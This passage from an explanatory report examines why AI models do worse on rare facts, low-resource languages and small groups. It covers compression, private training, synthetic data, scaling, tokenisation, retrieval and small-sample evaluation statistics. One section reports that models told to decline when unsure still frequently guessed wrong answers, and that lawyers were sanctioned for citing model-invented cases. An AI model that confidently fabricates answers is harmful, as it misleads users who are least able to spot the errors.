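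Their evidence covers only short answers, and a fact's rarity mattered less than the type of task or the required answer format. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that long-tail knowledge fared slightly worse than broad academic knowledge under quantisation and clearly worse under pruning.

### Languages after quantisation

Compression also tends to reduce quality more in languages with less training data. Marchisio and colleagues rounded the parameters of a 103-billion-parameter model to 4 bits. Automatic test scores fell by 0.7% in languages with Latin script and by 1.9% in the others. Fluent speakers compared the original model's answers to difficult prompts with those of a more carefully rounded version. In Japanese, the rounded version won 42% of the comparisons, although its automatic scores had dropped by only 1.7%. However, French speakers were just as critical, and on average the human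 ratings fell about equally for Latin and non-Latin scripts.

More recent figures vary by model. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested small models on multiple-choice questions with ten options, before and after rounding to 4 bits. The percentages below are for the larger version of each model.

| Language | Gemma 4 (E4B): before, after | Qwen 3.5 (4B): before, after |
|---|---|---|
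| English | 65.5, 61.2 | 66.0, 66.2 |
| Chinese | 54.4, 50.3 | 61.9, 58.3 |
| Russian | 58.5, 52.9 | 61.2, 62.8 |
| Japanese | 59.0, 53.2 | 59.0, 55.1 |
| Arabic | 48.6, 37.2 | 55.4, 52.7 |
| Hindi | 56.8, 52.9 | 3.6, 1.5 |
| Swahili | 49.2, 42.0 | 29.9, 23.0 |
| Yoruba | 23.0, 18.2 | 3.6, 2.4 |

Swahili scores fell by about seven points on both models, more than English scores fell on either. Arabic scores fell by 11.4 points on Gemma but 2.7 on Qwen. Qwen's Hindi and Yoruba scores were below the 10% expected from guessing even before compression, so they cannot show what effect compression had. This type of rounding uses no calibration data, so a bias towards English in that data cannot explain the differences.

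Harsher rounding produces larger gaps. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) used English calibration data to reduce a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3 bits. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of 1.35 in English, 3.04 in Japanese and 4.37 in Arabic.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell by about 22 points in both English (64.7% to 41.8%) and Korean (50.0% to 28.1%), but the harm was greater in Korean. Guessing alone gives 25% on this test, and the model kept 42% of its accuracy above that level in English and 12% in Korean.

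Translation shows a similar threshold. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) compressed an 8-billion-parameter model and used it to translate from English. With the best 4-bit method, automatic quality scores fell by less than two points for all six languages they tabulated. At 2 bits, scores still fell by no more than two points for Japanese and French, but by 16 for Bengali and 17 for Malayalam. Points on this scale are not strictly comparable between languages, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss.

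Pruning can affect languages just as unevenly. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that removing half the weights of the same model, Qwen3-8B, lowered its question-answering accuracy by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate loss of performance in languages other than English in a compressed model with 70 billion parameters, so the two results above may not apply to every compressed model.

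Repairs recover only part of the performance lost to compression. Thomas trained a small correction for each language and recovered an average of 28% of the accuracy that the Qwen model had lost outside English. Marie and Fujita replaced English calibration data with Bengali, which raised a 2-bit model's score for translation into Bengali from 44.9 to 48.0, compared with 75.6 for the uncompressed model.

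### How private training weakens rare examples

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The guarantee restricts the memorisation that Feldman considers necessary for one-off examples. In the earlier example, models classify a photograph correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 15% when not. With $\epsilon = 1$, training on the photograph could raise the 15% to about 41% at most. With $\epsilon = 6$, the formula allows 95%, so any harm to rare examples at that setting comes from how developers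 achieve the guarantee.

The standard method changes each training step. For every example, the computer works out the gradient $g$, the change to the weights that this example calls for. It then clips any gradient longer than a limit $S$:

$$g \;\rightarrow\; g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Finally, it adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and averages the result. If $S = 1$, clipping shortens a gradient of length 2 by half and one of length 12 by eleven-twelfths. Rare examples tend to have long gradients because the model is still getting them wrong, so clipping shortens theirs the most. The noise then distorts their remaining contribution more, because two or three rare examples cannot outweigh it the way hundreds of common examples with similar gradients can.

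Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500, which left two or three in each batch of 256. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97% on 8s and 99% on 2s. With only gradient clipping or only added noise, accuracy on 8s was 93%. With both, at an $\epsilon$ of about 6.2, it was 77%, while accuracy on 2s was 98%. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

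They found the same pattern in data about people. A model learned to classify faces by gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and private training lowered its accuracy more on the darker-skinned ones. The two sets of faces came from different collections, so differences between the photographs may account for part of this. Private training also lowered a classifier's accuracy more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples, than on the other tweets. Group size was not the only influence, since the private model did well on reptiles in a set of nature photographs even though they were fairly scarce.

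The obvious remedy, repeating rare examples or giving them more weight, does not combine directly with this method because it gives single records more influence than the privacy guarantee assumes. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) therefore looks for changes to private training itself that would prevent the uneven loss. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) measures the effect of privacy more precisely, by comparing how far each group's accuracy falls from the best non-private model to the private one. For the digits, private training lowered accuracy by 20 points on 8s and 1 point on 2s, so it accounts for 19 points of the 21-point gap between them, and the other 2 were already present without it.

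### Training on generated data

Suppose a generator reproduces each kind of example as often as it appeared in its training sample of 1,000. A kind that makes up one in a thousand real cases has a 37% chance of being absent from that sample, since $(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$. If it is absent, the generator never produces it, and neither can any later model that learns only from generated data. If each new generator trains on 1,000 examples from the previous one, the chance that this kind has vanished after ten rounds is about 84%. For a kind that makes up one case in a hundred, the chance is about 18%, and for one in ten it is practically zero.

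Shumailov and colleagues described this kind of decline in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that generated content already tends to leave out rare material, so real generators may lose the tail faster than the idealised one above.

The calculation assumes that the original data is thrown away. If the first 1,000 real examples stay in the training set, any rare kind among them stays too, although its share shrinks as generated examples are added. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when generated data is added to the real data instead of replacing it. Later theory supports this, with conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that complete replacement forces collapse in a simple statistical model, and that keeping even 1% real data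 changes this result. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real share approaches zero, but it also constructs cases outside its standard assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that training on a mixture of real and generated data generally gives worse results than training on the same total amount of real data, unless the generated share shrinks to zero. These theorems also concern error over the whole distribution, so a model could satisfy them and still fail on a group that makes up one case in a thousand.

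Developers could also deliberately generate data to fill in a rare group, but whether this can work depends on where the missing information would come from. In Waterbirds, pasting some of the birds shown on water onto pictures of forests would create more examples of the rare pairing of waterbirds with land, because the dataset already contains both the birds and the forests. A generator trained almost entirely on adult chest X-rays has no such source for the proportions of a small child's heart. It would produce more images of children without adding knowledge about them, and only real X-rays of children could reveal the errors in them.

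Models still handle common inputs fairly well after compression, privacy protection or training on synthetic data, because they have learned from thousands of similar examples and score their answer well above the alternatives. What a model knows about a rare case may depend on one or two examples and a small part of its capacity. Rounding the model's weights slightly, limiting the influence of each training example, or drawing a synthetic sample that happens to miss the case can be enough to erase that knowledge.

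## Do larger models and more data close the gap?

Larger models and more data only partly close the gap between rare and common inputs. Larger models trained on more data recall far more rare facts than their predecessors did, so accuracy on rare inputs has risen a great deal. The gap is harder to close because accuracy on common inputs rises too. It starts to close once accuracy on common inputs has little room left to improve. Today's strongest models seem to have reached that point for facts that appear in Wikipedia. There is much less evidence that the gap is closing for less widely used languages, dialects and informal spelling.

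### Accuracy follows frequency

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how a model's answers depend on the number of training documents that contain the relevant fact. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is rough. In a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

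People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also tested the effect of relevant documents directly by training a smaller model twice, once on the full dataset and once without any document relevant to a chosen set of questions. Removing those documents sharply lowered accuracy on questions about common facts but hardly changed it on questions about rare facts, most of which the model had already got wrong.

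*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in models that connect images with text. These models can sort photographs into categories using only the category names. This is called zero-shot classification, which suggests that the categories were absent from the training data. The researchers counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in both the image and the caption of training pairs, then compared those counts with the performance of 34 models. Each tenfold increase in frequency brought roughly the same gain in performance. The pattern remained when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so near-copies do not explain it.

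A relationship of this kind is called log-linear. If $f$ is the number of training examples of a concept, accuracy on it is approximately

$$A(f) = a + b \log_{10} f$$

where $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase. The figures for BLOOM imply a $b$ of about 10 percentage points. For a concept 1,000 times rarer, the formula gives

$$A(f/1000) = A(f) - 3b,$$

which is 30 points lower. Suppose one fact has 10,000 documents and another has ten. Giving the rarer fact another 9,990 documents would raise accuracy on it by 30 points. Giving the same number to the common fact would raise accuracy on it by only 3.

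The formula also shows why collecting more data of the same kind doesn't close the gap. If the whole dataset grows tenfold and its proportions stay the same, accuracy on each fact rises by 10 points and the gap stays at 30 points. Only targeted collection changes the proportions, and taking data from another part of the web probably won't change them enough. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that mostly the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

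Scaling up the model looked almost as discouraging in 2022. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as $10^{15}$. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The forecast assumed that later models would learn as inefficiently as BLOOM did.

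### Larger models can widen the gap before they narrow it

A straight line cannot describe accuracy for ever, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead. They asked 38 language models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked automatically whether each reference was real, correct and relevant. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

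$$\text{score} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of academic works on the topic, a stand-in for its frequency in the training data. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

The formula is based on the idea that a model stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the facts interfere with one another. The model recalls a fact when its signal stands out from this interference. A fact that appears often leaves a stronger signal. A larger model has more room, which reduces the interference, so size can make up for rarity. According to the formula, a topic 1,000 times rarer needs a model about 8.6 times as large to reach the same score, since $10^{3 \times 0.46/1.48} \approx 8.6$.

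The most common topic in the study was climate change, with about 1.2 million works. The rarest was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following scores.

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
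| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

A small model scores poorly on both climate change, the common topic, and the rare topic, so the gap between them is small. As models grow, the score for climate change rises faster at first, and the gap more than doubles. The gap narrows only when the climate change score approaches its ceiling. The score for the rare topic rises at every step, even while the gap widens.

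The last two rows extrapolate beyond the models used for the fit, which had at most 405 billion parameters, and there is reason to think they are optimistic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. It uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, and models with this design did worse than the formula predicts. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters.

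Size and frequency together explain 60% of the variation in scores, and scores for models of the same size differed by up to 0.23, so training methods matter too. The test also covers only academic references in English. Still, larger models could recall less-cited papers. The real papers recalled by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

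Udandarao and colleagues saw signs of the narrowing phase in image models. They collected 130,000 photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Some of that gap may exist because similar species are hard to tell apart, which would be true even if photographs of them were plentiful. Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the more accurate ones had smaller gaps.

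More data can also help with a rare item even when it adds no examples of that item. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested small language models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. It took pairs of sentences such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", swapped one noun from each, and checked whether the model gave the original sentences a higher probability than the altered ones, which guessing would get right half the time.

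Models trained on the larger collection did better even on words that appeared equally often in both, presumably because they had learned the surrounding words better. This departs from the simple frequency law, but the gap between common and rare words narrowed only slightly. Accuracy on word meaning was 32 points lower for words seen only once than for the most common words with the smaller collection, and 29 points lower with the larger one. The choice of model also mattered more for rare words. Among models trained on the larger collection, the difference between the best and worst was 3.8 times as large on the rarest words as on the most common ones.

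### Rare facts in 2026

The most capable models have improved quickly on obscure questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions, which they must answer from memory. The questions cover subjects such as law, health and software, and only an expert in the field should be able to answer them. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. In 2026, Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, reported 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 still answered 79% of the rest correctly.

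That is a large rise in overall performance, but it can't show whether the gap changed, because the test doesn't sort its questions by how common the facts are.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by popularity, measured by the number of visits to each page. They also distinguished facts the model had never stored from facts it had stored but couldn't recall when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, and the model had to pass all four. Two of the questions reversed the direction, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

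The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth, a gap of 5 points. But of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

Letting the model write out intermediate reasoning before answering (often called "thinking") raised recall by 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 points for rare ones, which narrowed the gap to 12.5 points. None of the questions needed several steps of reasoning, so the extra text probably helped the model recall facts it had stored. With thinking, models designed for it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored.

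Thinking narrowed the gap in recall between rare and popular facts in percentage points but widened it as a ratio. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 36.7% of the rare facts it had stored and 15.4% of the popular ones, so it failed 2.4 times as often on rare facts. With thinking, it failed to recall 16.6% and 4.1%, which raised the ratio to 4. People asking about obscure subjects are much better off with thinking switched on, but they get a larger share of the remaining errors.

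These results change Kandpal and colleagues' diagnosis, because a model that has stored a fact but can't recall it does not need a thousand times more documents about it. But the results may hold only for facts that Wikipedia covers. Even an unpopular Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a village's planning rules or the history of a small minority group, which may appear online once or not at all.

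*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts from less prominent sources. To find facts on which sources disagree, the researchers searched web pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the 1,094 questions, gave only one for 45.3%, and failed completely on 2.4%. Failure rates are low partly because the researchers kept only questions for which they could confirm both answers in authoritative sources.

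Larger models also did much better here. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 8.5% for the 397-billion-parameter model. The share of questions answered with both accounts rose more slowly, from 1.7% to 32.3%. A large model may therefore have some information about nearly every subject in the test and still leave out the less common version of events. This omission matters most when a minority's account of its own history differs from everyone else's.

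### Guessing when the answer is missing

A model that lacks a fact can say so or make something up. Jackson and colleagues told the models that declining was better than giving a wrong answer, and then measured how often they guessed anyway:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Per 100 questions, it failed to answer 61 correctly and gave a wrong answer to about 49 of those. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, fewer than half as many as GPT-5.

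Wrong answers have since become rarer, mainly because models know more. The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 with an accuracy of 79%, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It still guessed wrongly on more than half of the 21% of questions that it did not answer fully and correctly. Other models decline to answer far more readily, and versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate of such wrong guesses, at 4%.

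Guessing affects people unequally even when the model treats every question the same way, because most of its guesses are about rare subjects. Users are also least likely to notice mistakes about those subjects. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which error rates rose as a subject became less popular, but the model's confidence did not fall accordingly. They also describe lawyers who were sanctioned for submitting court cases that a language model had invented.

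### Languages, dialects and tokens

Anyone might ask about a rare fact, but people who use a rare language or dialect are affected every time they ask a question. Besides the weaker reasoning in African American Vernacular English, Badhe and colleagues' survey reports that models answered everyday questions about the United States accurately but did far worse on questions about Ethiopian culture asked in Amharic. Models were also more likely to produce unsafe content and stray from the user's instructions in languages with little training data.

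Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters. Models also did worse on these romanised messages than on messages in the same languages' own scripts, even when they seemed to have understood what the user meant.

The survey combines studies of different models and tests, so it can't show whether these gaps are shrinking. They were still large in small models in 2026. Even before compression, the larger Gemma 4 model in Soualhi's tests scored much lower in Swahili than in English, and far lower still in Yoruba. Stronger models may well score higher in all three languages, but researchers would have to test successive generations of models on the same translated questions to find out whether the gap has narrowed.

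Comparing languages also doesn't show whether a chatbot answers less accurately when a user writes imperfect English or mentions having little schooling. Testing this requires asking the same question and changing only how the user writes or is described.

Part of the gap between languages arises before the model starts to learn. A language model reads text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. A common way to build the list is to start with single characters, find the pair that occurs together most often in a large collection of text, add the combined pair to the list, and repeat until the list is full. If most of the text is English, most of the list will be English words and word parts. A common English word then becomes one token, while a word in Amharic or Yoruba may break into many.

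This raises the cost of using the model. If a message takes 100 tokens in English and 300 in another language, a service that charges by the token will charge three times as much for it in that language. The model can also read only a third as much text at once.

Splitting words can also weaken learning. If developers train a model on a fixed number of tokens, it can train on only a third as much text in a language that needs three times as many tokens for the same content. The model must also produce every piece of a word correctly. If it gets each token right 90% of the time, it will get a four-token word right only about 66% of the time ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). Badhe and colleagues add that the pieces often don't match meaningful parts of a word, so what the model learns about a piece in one word may mislead it in another.

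Romanised text probably has a similar problem. The Hindi word for "not" may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi", and each spelling can split into different tokens. The model then has fewer examples of each spelling to learn from, and it also has to learn that they are all the same word.

Splitting a word into tokens does no harm when the pieces carry meaning. Algayres and colleagues point out that a model can use a separate plural ending to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, even if the noun is rare in its training data. This may be why word frequency affected their models' accuracy on grammatical agreement less than their accuracy on meaning. A better list of tokens could therefore help small languages, but they would still lack training text.

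### Looking facts up

A model can answer a question about a rare fact without remembering it if a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the question, a method called retrieval. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy rose most on rare facts and became higher for them than for common ones. With an ordinary keyword search that returned three paragraphs, accuracy still improved at every level of frequency, and again most for rare facts.

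The search itself worked slightly less well for rare facts, so some of the gap moved from the model to the search engine. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the search finds a useful document. Accuracy is then

$$A = r A_{\text{found}} + (1-r) A_{\text{memory}}$$

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it has the right document. Without it, the model relies on memory and correctly answers 55% of questions about common facts and 25% about rare ones. If the search finds the right document for 90% of common-fact questions and 70% of rare-fact questions, overall accuracy will be 86.5% and 70.5%. Retrieval then cuts the gap from 30 points to 16, and most of the remaining gap exists because the search fails more often on rare facts.

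Rarity seems to matter much less when a model is given the facts. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) gave small open models database entries about well-known and obscure subjects to turn into sentences. In English, the models scored only 0.03 to 0.04 lower on obscure subjects for closeness of meaning to a reference text, a measure where most results were around 0.6. In Italian, one model scored 0.46 on obscure subjects and 0.45 on well-known ones. The paper reports a consistent bias against rare subjects, but its scores for word overlap often favoured them. Language made a bigger difference than rarity for some models, such as the one that scored 0.46 in Italian and 0.61 in English.

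Some tasks need knowledge that is hard to convey in a paragraph. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompt listed the relevant signs. The models had to recognise what the signs meant together. A search could help only if the model knew which signs to search for. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about specialist abbreviations, which a model has to understand before it can search for them efficiently.

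Searching every time has drawbacks too. According to Badhe and colleagues, it can make answers worse when the model could already have answered correctly without it, so some systems search only when a question looks obscure. That requires the model to detect which questions it can't answer reliably, and models that guess freely are bad at this. Search engines can also favour popular documents, and their owners can change which documents are included.

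Retrieval helps a person who asks in standard English about an obscure law that is online. It helps less when the person's community has published little, because there may be nothing to find. It also helps less when the model misreads the person's dialect or spelling, because the search will be based on that misreading.

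## How is performance on a small group measured?

Evaluators choose the groups and a metric, score the model separately on each group's test cases, compare the scores, and then work out what explains any gap. This procedure is called disaggregated evaluation. Its results are unreliable for small groups. A score based on 50 cases can easily be eight points off, and the lowest of 20 such scores will look bad even if the model serves every group equally well. Even a real gap does not always mean that the model is faulty.

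### Choosing the groups and the test cases

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated in advance. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for everything else that affects performance, such as the lighting in photographs of faces, so it is feasible only for a few groups. The paper describes most well-known evaluations as exploratory.

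The groups might be ethnic groups in a test of police face recognition, or accents in a test of speech recognition. If nobody recorded the relevant attribute, evaluators have to find the groups in some other way. Combining attributes quickly produces tiny groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used records of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category, so problems specific to them go unnoticed.

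The test also has to cover every stage where the system can fail. A face identification program can identify only the faces a detection program has found. Barocas and colleagues point out that a test using only those faces will miss any performance gap between groups caused by the detector.

The way evaluators select test cases also affects accuracy. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) simulated an evaluation of chatbot answers in which answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample. The estimates of user satisfaction were wrong, and larger samples did not correct them. Instead, the error ranges narrowed around the wrong values and missed the true ones more often. A company that mainly reviews conversations after complaints would have the same problem.

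### How precise is one group's score?

Suppose a model is right on 45 of a group's 50 test cases. Its observed accuracy is 90%, but another 50 cases would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ cases, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

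with $z = 1.96$. For 45 out of 50, it runs from about 79% to 96%. For 450 out of 500, it runs from 87% to 92%.

The more familiar method, which takes the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small samples. If the model is right on all 50 cases, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no error were possible, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

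Comparing two groups takes more data, because both scores are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly this many cases in each group:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a gap between 90% and 85% accuracy takes about 680 cases per group, assuming a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a gap half that size, between 90% and 87.5%, takes about 2,500 per group.

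Some metrics use only part of the data. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the true positive rate includes only patients who have the disease. If one patient in ten has it, finding 680 such patients in each group requires testing about 6,800 people per group.

A group may be too small for a statistical test to detect a disparity, however large. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. For example, if a system rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance one time in 16 (6.25%). This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result would not count as significant. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a statistical test detected the same 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

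When a group is small, a test that finds no gap is weak evidence of equal treatment. Herlihy and colleagues did not detect a difference between groups in the share of high-risk diabetes patients their model missed, but the intervals were so wide that they concluded the samples were too small to settle the question. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such groups unresolved and publishing their sizes, raw scores and intervals. If evaluators have reason to suspect harm, they can also examine which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

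### The worst of many groups

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, because some will score poorly by chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases. The lowest of the 20 scores will average between 81% and 82%, and the highest about 97%. An evaluator would then report a gap of about 15 points between groups with the same true accuracy. If the same 1,000 cases formed five groups of 200, the lowest score would average between 87% and 88%. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends partly on how finely the evaluator divides the data.

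Which group is worst can also change from one test to the next. In experiments with four groups, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found settings in which the group that was most often worst ranked last in only 30 to 41% of evaluations. If all four had been equally likely to be worst, the figure would have been about 25%.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, show how this noise affects claims of progress. They tested 36 alternative instructions for a language model recognising toxic comments that mention different identities, such as religions or races. The best instruction raised the worst group's score by 1.9 points. But even if none of the 36 had been a true improvement, the best would have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average, by luck alone. In another experiment, which used sentence pairs, dividing the same examples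 into ten random groups reduced the number of statistically significant gains from 17 to zero, although the instructions were just as effective.

The worst score can also understate an improvement. When the model was tested on recognising toxic comments in six languages, it did worst in Amharic. One instruction raised its Amharic score by 6.1 points, but German then became the worst language, so the worst score rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov therefore also track the group that was worst at the start. It is safest to do this on a fresh test sample, because that group's first score may have been low partly by chance.

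### Corrections for small groups

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined common summaries of disparity, including the difference between the best and worst groups, and found that all of them overstate the true differences on average. For the variance between groups, they worked out the exact size of the error. Let $Y_k$ be the observed score of group $k$, $\mu_k$ its true score and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance that comes from testing only a sample. With $K$ groups,

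$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

In the example with 20 equally well-served groups, each group's sampling variance $\sigma_k^2$ is $0.9 \times 0.1 / 50 = 0.0018$. The true variance between groups is zero, but the observed variance will also average 0.0018, a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Subtracting the average sampling variance removes this excess.

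A common way to calculate an interval for the corrected figure is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the figure each time. The redrawing adds noise of its own, so the evaluator has to subtract roughly twice as much. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with equal true accuracy. None of 1,000 bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero with the single correction, but 99.7% did with the double correction.

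They also applied the double correction to a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Without the correction, the true positive rate seemed to differ between racial groups and between age groups. With it, the intervals for these differences included zero, so the differences could have been noise.

The corrected variance describes the overall spread, but it does not give a better estimate for any particular group. Shrinkage does, by pulling each group's score towards the average $\bar Y$:

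$$\hat\mu_k = \gamma_k Y_k + (1-\gamma_k)\bar Y, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the true variance between groups, which the evaluator estimates from the data. Suppose the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points around an average of 90%, and one group scores 80%. If that score comes from 50 cases, $\gamma_k$ is about 0.47 and the estimate becomes 85.3%. If it comes from 1,000 cases, the estimate is 80.5%, close to the original score.

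Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate overall but introduces some bias. If a small group really fares much worse than the rest, its estimate will be too favourable, which is a good reason to publish the raw score too.

Herlihy and colleagues refine the idea with a regression that uses what related groups have in common. In simplified form, a group's true score is

$$\mu_g = \theta_0 + \theta_{\text{ethnicity}} + \theta_{\text{age}} + \theta_{\text{sex}} + \theta_{\text{combination}}$$

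The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 uses the results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other patients over 80. The last term captures any effect specific to this combination, and a penalty keeps every term except $\theta_0$ close to zero unless the data support a larger value. For groups of at most 25 patients, the regression was much more accurate than the raw scores, although simpler forms of shrinkage did about as well. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

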